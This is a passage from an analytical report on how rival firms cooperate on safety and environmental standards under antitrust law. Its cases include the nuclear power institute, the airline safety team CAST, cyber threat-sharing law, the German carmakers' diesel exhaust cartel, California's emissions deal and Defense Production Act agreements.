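Utilities accepted this partly because an accident at one plant harms them all. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants one another's insurers, an arrangement he calls a "suicide pact". If all 66 sites were equally risky, 97 per cent of the danger to a utility that owned two of them would come from plants it did not control.

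Insurance also gave them a more direct reason. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers plant damage and the cost of interrupted power, and it charges less for sites with good grades. Policyholders must either be active members of the institute or show that they have equivalent oversight. By 2011, no utility had left the institute.

The institute has no legal authority over utilities, as the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The institute therefore could not force changes at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where its inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. It sent more inspectors and stern letters,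 but the company's response did not satisfy it. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company proposed a plan for restarting the plant, a panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the institute first reported the problems.

### Who could see the results, and who could not

The institute shows a plant's assessment only to the utility's own executives and managers. It uses a private website to share lessons that might help others, without naming the plant. It notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. Since August 1990 the NRC has also required its resident inspectors to read every report on their plant, but they may not keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. In 1991 GAO listed the insurer among those who received the reports. Twenty years later,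 according to the oil spill commission, the insurer could look at the ratings in the institute's office but could not take copies.

The public sees none of these documents. In 1990 a federal court ruled that the NRC could withhold the institute's reports on plant events from freedom of information requests. The institute's officials told GAO that publication would make utilities less candid. They argued that a company worried about its reputation would aim to meet the legal minimum instead of exceeding it.

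Even when secrecy didn't endanger a plant, it could keep outsiders from checking whether utilities acted on safety warnings. On about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to issue its own public notice about a hazard because the institute had already warned the utilities in private. One case involved wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable the safety system the valve belonged to. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it was dropping roughly one in sixteen. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when the institute had already warned the utilities.

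The institute seems to have operated without special antitrust protection. GAO checked its relationship with the NRC against federal laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and advisory committees, but not against antitrust law. The utilities also faced less antitrust risk than carmakers did, because in 1979 most of them held local monopolies and hardly competed for customers, so nuclear power is a poor guide to industries whose members do compete. The oil spill commission, for example, wrote that oil executives would need assurances that nobody could later use joint safety work as the basis for an antitrust claim. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal agency for offshore drilling, expected companies to resist inspections that might reveal their technology to rivals.

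Utilities would have trouble using the institute to hold one another back. Its objectives go beyond the NRC's minimum requirements, and each company decides how to meet them. A company that gets ahead earns a better grade and cheaper insurance, and its rivals cannot veto its improvements. For the oil industry, the commission also insisted that a new safety institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of lobbying against stricter safety rules. In the smog programme, the carmakers' association had handled both the cooperation and the lobbying.

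### Did the institute or the regulator make plants safer?

According to the oil spill commission, nuclear plants ran more efficiently over the institute's first thirty years, had significantly fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and cut "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. The quoted phrase probably refers to workers' combined exposure to radiation, which the institute tracks. The commission concluded that the institute "does appear to have helped", and the figures don't support a much stronger claim.

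The radiation comparison starts in the 1980s, after the institute was already at work, so it can't show what changed when the institute began. There are also no non-members to compare with because, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities have belonged continuously since the start. Plants also had commercial reasons to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts.

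Devanney gives the institute the credit. He describes its inspectors as experienced plant operators who knew what to look for, and the NRC's as inept paper-pushers. Some NRC staff partly supported this view, telling GAO that the institute's evaluations resembled the NRC's special inspections of plant management but were more comprehensive. The NRC had increased those inspections from three plants in fiscal year 1979 to ten in 1981, but in 1982 it cut them to between three and six a year because the institute was doing similar work. Some peer inspections therefore replaced official ones, so total scrutiny grew by less than the number of the institute's visits would suggest.

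The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio exposed a weakness in that kind of inspection. An NRC team reviewed the plant's management in the summer of 1984, yet equipment failures and operator errors later disabled its feedwater system. The NRC had recommended an extra pump in 1979 but had given the utility time to consider alternatives, and the pump was not in place when the failures came. The NRC then switched to inspections that followed a single safety system from design to testing. Because the regulator was changing its methods in the same decade as the institute was gaining influence, their effects cannot be separated by looking at a national trend.

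The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted both bodies for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and questions whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial. The oil spill commission thought industry inspection could supplement government regulation but not replace it. It cited the utilities that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash and followed their own voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back, and in 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

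Peach Bottom is better evidence than the national figures because each body's role can be traced. Changing the management there took both the institute and the NRC, which still work closely together. The institute wrote the industry's section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, so it helped write an official account of its own value.

### How airlines chose shared fixes

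After a crisis in US airline safety in the mid-1990s, a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). Manufacturers and airlines had already formed a team to look for solutions. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, brought industry and government together. In April 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a wider programme, Safer Skies, with steering committees for different branches of aviation.

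The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) sorts recorded accidents by type, such as loss of control in flight or flying an intact aircraft into the ground, and ranks the types by "fatality risk", measured in full planeloads. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one planeload and a crash that kills half counts as half, whatever the size of the aircraft. If two crashes of one type kill everyone on board and ten accidents of another type each kill 5 per cent, the rarer type scores 2 and the more common one 0.5, so the team would look for ways to prevent the rarer type first. The latest ranking, CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), covers 65 accidents with a combined risk of 13.9 planeloads, an average of about a fifth of a planeload each.

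The team then develops safety measures against the main risks, and airlines adopt them voluntarily. Besides studying past crashes, the team now uses voluntary reports of hazards and mistakes from airline employees to look for risks that have not yet caused an accident, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

Like the nuclear institute, CAST seems to have worked within ordinary antitrust law, since accident data reveals little about fares or routes. The government's presence on the team does not by itself give the airlines immunity, just as official encouragement did not give the carmakers immunity. CAST's published rankings give totals for each type of accident and do not name airlines.

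Because adoption is voluntary, an airline can install a fix before its rivals do, or go further than the team recommends, so a slow company cannot delay a fast one. A slow company can also ignore the team, unless the FAA makes the recommendation a rule. Airlines do have a strong reason to want their rivals to be safe, since a crash can frighten passengers away from flying with any airline.

### Checking the 83 per cent claim

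According to the FAA, the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and NHTSA (2016), the road safety agency, used the same wording. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation reference site SKYbrary, credits the team's measures alone and dates the achievement to 2007. *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*, from the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, credits pilots and carriers for much of the improvement, with CAST setting the priorities.

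The claim also uses a different measure, fatality risk, from the original target. GAO reported in 2000 that the government's goal was an 80 per cent cut in fatal accidents per million flight hours. Fatality risk also depends on how many people survive. If an airline industry had ten fatal accidents in each of two periods, over the same number of flight hours, and everyone on board died in the earlier accidents but only a fifth did in the later ones, fatality risk would fall by 80 per cent while the fatal accident rate stayed the same. The FAA's figure may still be a good measure of danger to passengers, but it doesn't show that the industry met the 1997 goal.

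Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell by 52 per cent, from one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk has roughly halved every ten years for five decades, so the trend began long before CAST.

If American risk had followed the world trend, it would have fallen by about half over the decade. The FAA's figure implies that it fell by 83%. CAST could account for some of the difference, but so could other changes in American aviation. The comparison is also rough, because the worldwide figures measure risk per boarding. American airlines were probably already safer than average, which may have made further gains harder, and airlines abroad could copy fixes that CAST had developed.

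The small number of crashes also makes the percentage unreliable. The 13.9 planeloads over the 23 years to 2022 average 0.6 a year, so one bad crash can exceed the usual total for a year. A comparison of two single years would depend heavily on which years one chose. CAST may well have made flying safer sooner, but the 83 per cent figure does not measure its contribution.

### Sharing signs of cyberattacks

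A company under cyberattack often has information that would help other targets, such as the technical signature of the attacker's software. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as Mondaq explains. The statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It did not give the same assurance about exchanges of information on prices, output, costs, customers or business plans. In 2026 the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division alluded to the statement when AI companies asked about cooperating on safety.

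The 2014 statement was only guidance. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies firmer protection by exempting them from antitrust and other liability when they share signs of a threat with the federal government or with each other.

Nobody inspects or grades the companies under the Act, and sharing is voluntary. A company can choose whether to send a warning to the government, to another company or to a membership group such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, so no single body sees all the data. The exemption covers exchanging threat information but not agreeing on what to sell or when, so companies have little opportunity to hold one another back. A company that learns of an attack can strengthen its defences without waiting for its competitors. The more likely failure is that companies take warnings from others and contribute few of their own.

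Good evidence of how much the Act increased sharing is hard to find, but its lapses offer a rough test. The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it with short extensions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two periods without protection. If companies had depended on the exemption, they should have shared less during those periods.

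Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, so his admission of little change is credible, though it is one person's impression. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, had proposed making the protection retroactive.

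A third possibility is that ordinary antitrust law already allowed most of this sharing, as the agencies had said in 2014. In that case, the Act mainly reassured cautious lawyers. Business groups disagree. In November 2026, 35 associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told congressional leaders that defenders' speed in sharing information "depends on the legal certainty" the Act provides. Their members benefit from its protection, so they have a reason to overstate its importance.

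Factors other than legal protection also affected how quickly warnings spread. Daniel said that the government's cybersecurity agency was issuing fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now added explanatory detail for only some newly discovered software flaws. He blamed funding and staff cuts.

Congress also passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the government, generally within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Companies do not have to agree on anything with a rival to do this. But the law takes effect only through a detailed rule, which was still under White House review four years later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had objected to the rule's cost and scope. The voluntary law has been easier to start using,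 though it has been harder to keep in force.

### The fight over the 2015 Act's renewal

A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked any long renewal that does not ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a dispute that has little to do with antitrust. Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, one of them without changes.

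The House instead put a renewal of the Act in its annual defence bill. Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of artificial intelligence and update the procedures for sharing, according to MeriTalk. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's own version had failed eight days earlier, 50 to 46, because of disagreements over military action against Iran and the size of the defence budget.

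By December some lawmakers feared that Congress would fail to pass a defence bill for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Negotiators were considering attaching the defence bill to the next stopgap funding bill. If the long renewal fails, its prospects may improve in January 2027, when Republicans lose control of the Senate and Paul loses his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension without changes.

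## Clean-car agreements in California and Europe, 2006 to 2023

Half a century after the American smog programme, competition authorities in Europe and the United States again investigated carmakers for cooperating on emissions. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union, fined two German groups for agreeing with a third not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2019 four carmakers promised California they would cut emissions more than federal policy required. The US Justice Department investigated them and found no violation.

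### What the German carmakers agreed

Diesel engines emit oxides of nitrogen. In 2007, European law set minimum standards for these emissions, to take effect in stages, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. Carmakers can meet the standards with selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. This cuts the emissions by 90 per cent, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. AdBlue is stored in its own tank, which needs refilling.

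The size of that tank limits how well the car can clean its exhaust. Suppose a car carries 10 litres and uses 1 litre per 1,000 km, so it needs refilling every 10,000 km. If its engineers double the dose to remove more pollution, the driver has to refill every 5,000 km, or the car needs a 20-litre tank, which takes up more space and adds weight.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss the technology. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km. For most of them that meant 8 to 10 litres, assuming average consumption of 0.8 to 1.0 litre per 1,000 km. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, gives these figures. The companies knew that a larger dose could clean better than the rules required in some real driving conditions, but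 they signalled to one another that they would not aim for that. They also exchanged figures on the tanks, ranges and assumed consumption of particular models. The contacts ended on 1 October 2014, when the companies confirmed they could not agree on a uniform tank size.

The European Commission found that the carmakers had limited technical development, which Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits, although they had not discussed prices, costs or quantities. It classed the conduct as a restriction "by object", the nearest European equivalent of a per se violation in US law, so it did not have to prove any effect on the market.

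The companies broke the law when their technical talks began to cover how far each would exceed the legal minimum. According to the European Commission, this removed their uncertainty about what their rivals would do. The American carmakers' common launch date had similarly removed the fear of a faster rival. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's head of competition policy, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong".

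### The fines and Daimler's immunity

Daimler reported the contacts to the Commission on 9 December 2015, more than a year after they ended. The Commission has a leniency policy like the American one, and Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it was the first to confess. Volkswagen applied for leniency seven months later and received a 45 per cent reduction in its fine, while BMW did not apply.

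The Commission started with 16 per cent of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the system, multiplied by the 5.27 years the conduct had lasted. It added another 16 per cent of those sales as a deterrent, called an "entry fee". It then took off 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and 10 per cent because the companies settled. BMW's fine of €372.8 million was about 72 per cent of its 2013 sales of the cars concerned. Volkswagen's was €502.4 million, bringing the total to €875.2 million.

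Immunity should make agreements to hold back less stable, since a company that reports one can gain even if customers do not reward it for a cleaner car. It could also make companies wary of joint work whose legality is unclear. Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation for the first time, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*.

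### What the Commission allowed

Because the case was novel, the Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. On the day of the decision, Olivier Guersent, head of its competition department, wrote to them about eight topics he saw no reason to pursue. The table summarises his letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021).

| What the companies did together | Why officials accepted it |
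|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing the fluid | Each company supplied its own data for each model |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, and cleaning did not suffer |
| Wrote specifications for parts | These set a minimum, and each company could demand more |
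| Discussed quality standards for the fluid | Producers could make one fluid for all the cars |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car by its warning light |
| Discussed a refill network | The cars needed one, and companies could share demand data in anonymous, combined form |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It concerned legislation only, and they could not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market |

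Most of these reasons depend on whether a company could still outdo the others. The specifications for parts were minimum standards that a more ambitious company could exceed, but the understanding about the legal minimum was in effect an upper limit.

The position in the last row is more lenient than the American decree of 1969, which barred joint positions before regulators on emission standards. European officials did not object as long as the companies only tried to influence legislation. Guersent's letter did not address the risk that a joint position hides what the most capable company could do. The letter gave only his department's view, so it did not bind the Commission.

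### Whether the talks made cars dirtier

BMW accepted the fine but denied that the talks had affected its cars. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its spokesman Michael Rebstock wrote that the companies had wanted the petroleum industry to build a refill network and had discussed this openly with industry associations. When it became clear that the network would not be built soon, BMW fitted tanks well above the agreed size, with two tanks in most vehicles. It also added a second type of catalytic converter, which reduced the cars' use of the fluid.

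The Commission's summary partly supports BMW. None of the companies introduced the uniform tank sizes or ranges they had discussed, and their tanks remained much larger. The Commission also dropped a charge that they had delayed particle filters for petrol cars, because it lacked evidence. It found no sign that they had coordinated on "defeat devices", the illegal software that cheats emissions tests. BMW set aside about €1.4 billion for a possible fine in 2019 and released about €1 billion of it in May 2021.

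As with the smog programme, the authorities had good evidence of an understanding and much weaker evidence of what it delayed. In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled the European car industry from 2007 to 2018 to estimate the harm. In their account, regulators monitor emissions imperfectly, so a company can profit by breaking the rules, and it can expect a smaller penalty if its rivals break them too. Smaller fluid tanks also freed boot space and cut production costs. They estimated that both buyers and carmakers gained from the collusion, but that the extra pollution left society €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off.

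Their estimate depends on what the companies would have done without the talks, which is hard to establish because the actual tanks differed from the agreed ones. Their account also involves cars that broke the emission rules, and the Commission did not decide whether any did. If they are right that buyers gained, a competition authority that counted only buyers' interests would have had no reason to object. But Vestager said that buyers had lost the chance to choose less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

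### California's deal with four carmakers

BMW and Volkswagen were already facing the Commission's charges when they joined Ford and Honda in a deal with the California Air Resources Board in July 2019. The Trump administration was preparing to loosen federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions and fuel use. The four companies volunteered to follow limits closer to the Obama administration's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Justice Department puts the brakes on investigation of automakers*. Together they held about 30 per cent of the American car market.

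By early September the Justice Department had opened an antitrust investigation. Officials wanted to know whether the companies had agreed among themselves on the outlines of the deal, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Of Auto Makers In CA Emissions Deal*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only such agreements. Four companies that separately accept the same terms from California have made no agreement with each other, but they have agreed to restrict competition if they settle on the strictest limit any of them will accept before negotiating with the state.

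The Department told the companies on 7 February 2020 that it had closed the investigation without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*). It had found no violation but published no statement (Davenport, 2020, *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Against Automakers That Sided With California*, *New York Times*). Other companies therefore could not learn whether it had found no violation because the four had negotiated separately, because they had dealt with a state regulator, or because they had promised to do more instead of less.

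Some Democrats suspected that the administration was trying to scare other carmakers away from the deal. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the outcome "a big loss for the president and his weaponization of federal agencies", according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Closes Antitrust Probe of Automakers Over Emissions Deal*. The administration had dismissed the deal as a "PR stunt" and, in the month the investigation became public, declared that California could not set its own vehicle emission standards.

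There is little evidence on whether the investigation discouraged later cooperation. The four companies did not abandon the deal, and Volvo joined them when California turned it into binding agreements in August 2020. Other large carmakers stayed out, but that may have been only because weaker federal limits were cheaper to meet. The investigation lasted about five months and led to no fines, so it is a mild example of the legal risk companies can face when they agree to exceed federal requirements.

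The Californian deal avoided the main weakness of the carmakers' joint promises in the 1960s. Each company made its commitment to a regulator, and the commitment set a minimum standard for its emissions, so a company that could do better did not have to wait for the others.

### Do rivals invest more if they can agree on it?

Companies that want permission to cooperate on greener products often argue that none of them can afford to go first. Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel, economists in Amsterdam and Tel Aviv, examined the case for letting them coordinate. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, modelled two firms that sell similar but not identical products. Each firm first decides how green to make its product and then how much of it to sell. The model uses four quantities:

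- *v* is how green a firm's product is, measured by how much more buyers will pay for it.
- *A* is the most that anyone would pay for an ordinary version, minus the cost of making it.
- γ is how easily buyers switch between the two products, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the products are identical).
- *r* sets the cost of greenness. Reaching level *v* costs rv²/2, so the cost grows faster than the benefit.

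The table compares four arrangements when *A* is 10, *r* is 2 and γ is 0.5.

| What the firms decide together | Formula for greenness | Greenness per firm | Output per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4A / [r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4] | 2.71 | 5.08 |
| Greenness | 2A / [r(2 + γ)² − 2] | 1.90 | 4.76 |
| Output | A(2 − γ) / [4r(1 − γ²) − (2 − γ)] | 3.33 | 4.44 |
| Both | A / [2r(1 + γ) − 1] | 2.00 | 4.00 |

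Firms that coordinate their green investment invest the least. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If one firm makes its product greener by one unit, it sells 0.53 more units and its rival sells 0.13 fewer.
2. As in the Belgian model of joint research, only partners take the rival's loss into account. An extra unit of greenness is therefore worth a quarter less to them, and both firms do less.
3. If the firms set output together, they produce more of whichever product buyers will pay more for. One extra unit of greenness now moves 0.67 units of output to the greener firm and takes 0.33 from its rival. Each firm therefore invests more, to win a larger share of their joint output.
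4. If they coordinate both decisions, they no longer compete for that share, and investment falls again.

Buyers do not necessarily gain from greener products, because the firms raise prices to match what buyers will pay. In the model, buyers are better off only if they buy more of the product. Coordination on greenness lowers output, so it cannot benefit them. A cartel on output alone can, if the products are close substitutes and making them greener costs little. With γ at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, each firm in such a cartel sells 4.76 units, against 4.54 under competition. But the firms then invest far more than is best for society, 7.14 instead of 3.85.

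The results change if one firm's investment also makes buyers think better of its rival, perhaps because they credit the whole industry. Suppose the rival gets a share *s* of the increase in what buyers will pay. Firms that coordinate their investment then invest more than competing firms if *s* is above γ/2, which is 0.25 in the example. For identical products the threshold is 0.5, as in the Belgian model. In the example, if *s* is above about 0.37, coordination on greenness also leads to more investment than the output cartel does.

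Schinkel and Spiegel also tested the European legal requirement that buyers receive a fair share of the benefits. If partners may coordinate their greenness only when buyers end up no worse off than under competition, they have to invest as much as competing firms would, so the agreement achieves nothing. An output cartel under the same condition often does worse than competition. In the example, its members would reach a greenness of 2.54 instead of 2.71, because they can no longer win sales from each other by investing.

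The model's main assumption is that buyers will pay for greenness. Some may pay for a car that burns less fuel, which helps explain why carmakers could accept California's terms. Few would pay much for lower nitrogen oxide emissions, so the model applies less well to the German case, where the companies' main reason to clean exhaust was regulation. The model also leaves out people who never buy the product but care about how it is made, though Schinkel and Spiegel argue that counting them would strengthen their conclusion, since companies produce the least greenness when they coordinate on it. Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren later found, in *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, that coordinating green investment still reduces it when making products greener also raises or lowers production costs.

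### The European guidelines of 2023

European authorities had dealt with several such agreements before 2023. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement between washing machine manufacturers to stop making energy-inefficient models. Buyers would save electricity and water, and the manufacturers would still compete on price, washing performance and brand. The Commission's 2001 guidelines had a chapter on environmental agreements, but the 2011 version dropped it.

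Dutch officials were more willing to allow such agreements in principle than in practice. The Dutch competition authority objected when energy companies agreed to close five coal power plants, about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. It reasoned that electricity prices would rise, and that other polluters would buy the plants' emission allowances and cancel much of the benefit. It also rejected an agreement between supermarkets to replace ordinary chicken with meat from better-treated birds. Shoppers were willing to pay more for the better meat, but not enough to make up for losing the cheaper kind.

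In June 2023 the Commission adopted new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, again with a chapter on sustainability. It includes a safe harbour for common standards, such as a shared limit on packaging or a green label. The standard has to meet six conditions:

1. The process for writing it is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
2. Companies that do not want to adopt it have no obligation to comply.
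3. Companies that adopt it may accept binding requirements but stay free to go further.
4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
5. Outsiders can adopt it later on fair terms.
6. Either it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies taking part have no more than 20 per cent of any affected market.

A standard that fails a condition can still be lawful, but the companies have to justify it in the ordinary way. The German carmakers' understanding would have failed the third condition, because they had signalled that none would exceed the legal minimum. A deal like California's would easily pass the third condition, but with 30 per cent of the market, its members would have to show that it did not significantly raise car prices.

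The guidelines also relax the rule on compensating buyers. A benefit to the wider public can count if the buyers largely belong to the group that enjoys it, as when drivers also breathe cleaner city air. In a talk, Schinkel (2023) argued against widening the test in this way. He urged authorities to "demand full consumer compensation" and to ask whether an agreement was needed to move an industry to greener products and keep it there. He thought they would do better to pursue polluting cartels and mergers.

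His model also suggests that the safe harbour is likely to achieve little unless one firm's investment helps the others enough for them to want a high standard, or a regulator gives them another reason to accept one. Because companies remain free to exceed the standard, a low one cannot hold anyone back, but it changes nothing if competition would have taken them further anyway. A higher one would force them to invest more, and they would not agree to that if each firm's gains came mostly at its rivals' expense.

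## Emergency agreements under the Defense Production Act, 1950 to 2026

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides for much closer supervision than the European safe harbour, under which companies judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions. Federal officials chair the meetings at which rivals write their agreement. The officials also send the transcripts to both antitrust agencies and approve the final text. In return, the companies get a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, even over conduct that is normally per se illegal. Most of these agreements aim to raise the output of something in short supply, so they are only indirect evidence about safety work.

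### Immunity for acts the President requested

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, to give President Harry Truman more control over private production. *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020) traces the later changes to section 708. The section originally gave companies immunity for any "act or omission" that the President requested under a voluntary agreement or programme.

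Companies needed immunity because wartime production can require cooperation that antitrust law forbids. The fastest way to build a thousand tanks, for example, may be for one manufacturer to make all the hulls and its rival all the turrets, with neither bidding for the other's share. Dividing work this way is ordinarily per se illegal. Within a year the government had approved 30 agreements, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and tactical trucks.

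Oil companies also cooperated under the Act. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, American companies agreed on how to replace the lost supply, and during the Suez crisis of 1956 and 1957 they coordinated shipments to Europe. In January 1957, during this work, the companies raised the price of American crude oil. Critics in Congress suspected that the emergency had helped the industry at the public's expense. The Justice Department prosecuted 29 oil companies over the increase, and a federal judge acquitted them in 1960. The acquittal leaves open whether the joint work on shipping made it easier for the companies to follow each other's prices, which is lawful without an agreement.

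### The tighter rules of 1975

In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence. A company that used the defence had to justify its actions in court and prove that it had acted in good faith. The Senate committee argued in its report, which Toto and colleagues quote, that antitrust immunity "should never be granted except in language that limits and narrows" it.

Congress also removed one kind of oil agreement from section 708. Since March 1976, agreements to carry out the international scheme for sharing oil in an emergency have had to follow a separate procedure, which is the only one that applies to them under the U.S. Code.

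The good-faith requirement lasted until 1991. A House committee called it "vague and unreasonably difficult". A company can prove that it attended a meeting and followed a written plan more easily than it can prove its motives to a jury years later, after the plaintiff has searched its files. Congress therefore reversed the burden on motive, so the plaintiff must now show that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". It also made the defence depend on the government having authorised and actively supervised the agreement.

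### How an agreement gets approved

The procedure has seven stages. The first four come mainly from the text of section 708 (*50 U.S.C. § 4558 Voluntary Agreements and Plans of Action*, 2023), and the last three from Toto and colleagues' account of the law and its regulations.

1. **Finding.** The President finds that current conditions may be "a direct threat to the national defense" or to the programmes that prepare for it. He can delegate this power, but only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
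2. **Permission to talk.** The official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before consulting companies. The Attorney General must also approve the talks in advance, after hearing the FTC's views. Under the regulations, the official's proposal has to set out the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the finding and the companies likely to take part.
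3. **Rules.** The official issues rules for developing and carrying out agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval. The government must publish them at least thirty days before they take effect, and anyone affected can petition to change them.
4. **Meetings.** The official or a delegate chairs the meetings, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC present. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the *Federal Register*. Outsiders can send in written views and can usually attend. The chair sends a verbatim transcript to both antitrust agencies, and any resulting agreement goes to them and to Congress.
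5. **Approval.** The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must then find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve its purpose, and that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement at all.
6. **Supervision.** The companies may adopt plans of action, which set out how they will carry out the agreement. The antitrust agencies check that they stay within its terms, and a government employee attends their meetings. Officials can close a meeting to the public to protect national security or trade secrets.
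7. **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless the government extends it or ends it sooner.

Officials can skip the ten-day consultation if the President personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary after an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure. They still need the Attorney General's approval.

The finding in stage 1 is fairly easy to make, since it requires only conditions that "may" pose a threat. Presidents have also interpreted national defence broadly when using the Act's other powers. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, reports in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) that successive administrations have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of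 an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He mainly objects to subsidies for favoured industries, but a broad definition would also make it easier to start a voluntary agreement.

The test in stage 5 is harder to pass. For example, if mask makers could meet demand during an epidemic by pooling their forecasts of hospital orders, the Attorney General should refuse an agreement that also divides the hospitals between them. The FTC can object, but its view does not bind the Attorney General. The Attorney General serves the President who wants the agreement, so this check is weaker than a court's would be.

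Under section 708, the Justice Department has to agree before another department can begin the talks. This prevents the kind of conflict the carmakers faced, when the health secretary asked for a common date and the Justice Department later sued over common dates.

### What the defence covers

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State". A company has to prove that it was developing or carrying out an agreement that the President initiated, that it complied with section 708 and its regulations, and that it followed the agreement's terms.

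Suppose two mask makers have an approved plan under which one supplies hospitals in the east and the other hospitals in the west. A group of hospitals sues, claiming that the lack of competition cost it $10 million. If the companies kept to the plan, the defence protects them from the $30 million in treble damages they could otherwise owe, even if prices rose.

If the two sales directors also agreed by telephone to divide up construction firms, the defence would not cover that arrangement, because the plan does not mention construction firms. The directors could go to prison. The companies could also lose protection for the hospital plan if they discussed it at a meeting without the required government employee, because that would break the regulations. The companies therefore have a strong reason to keep officials present.

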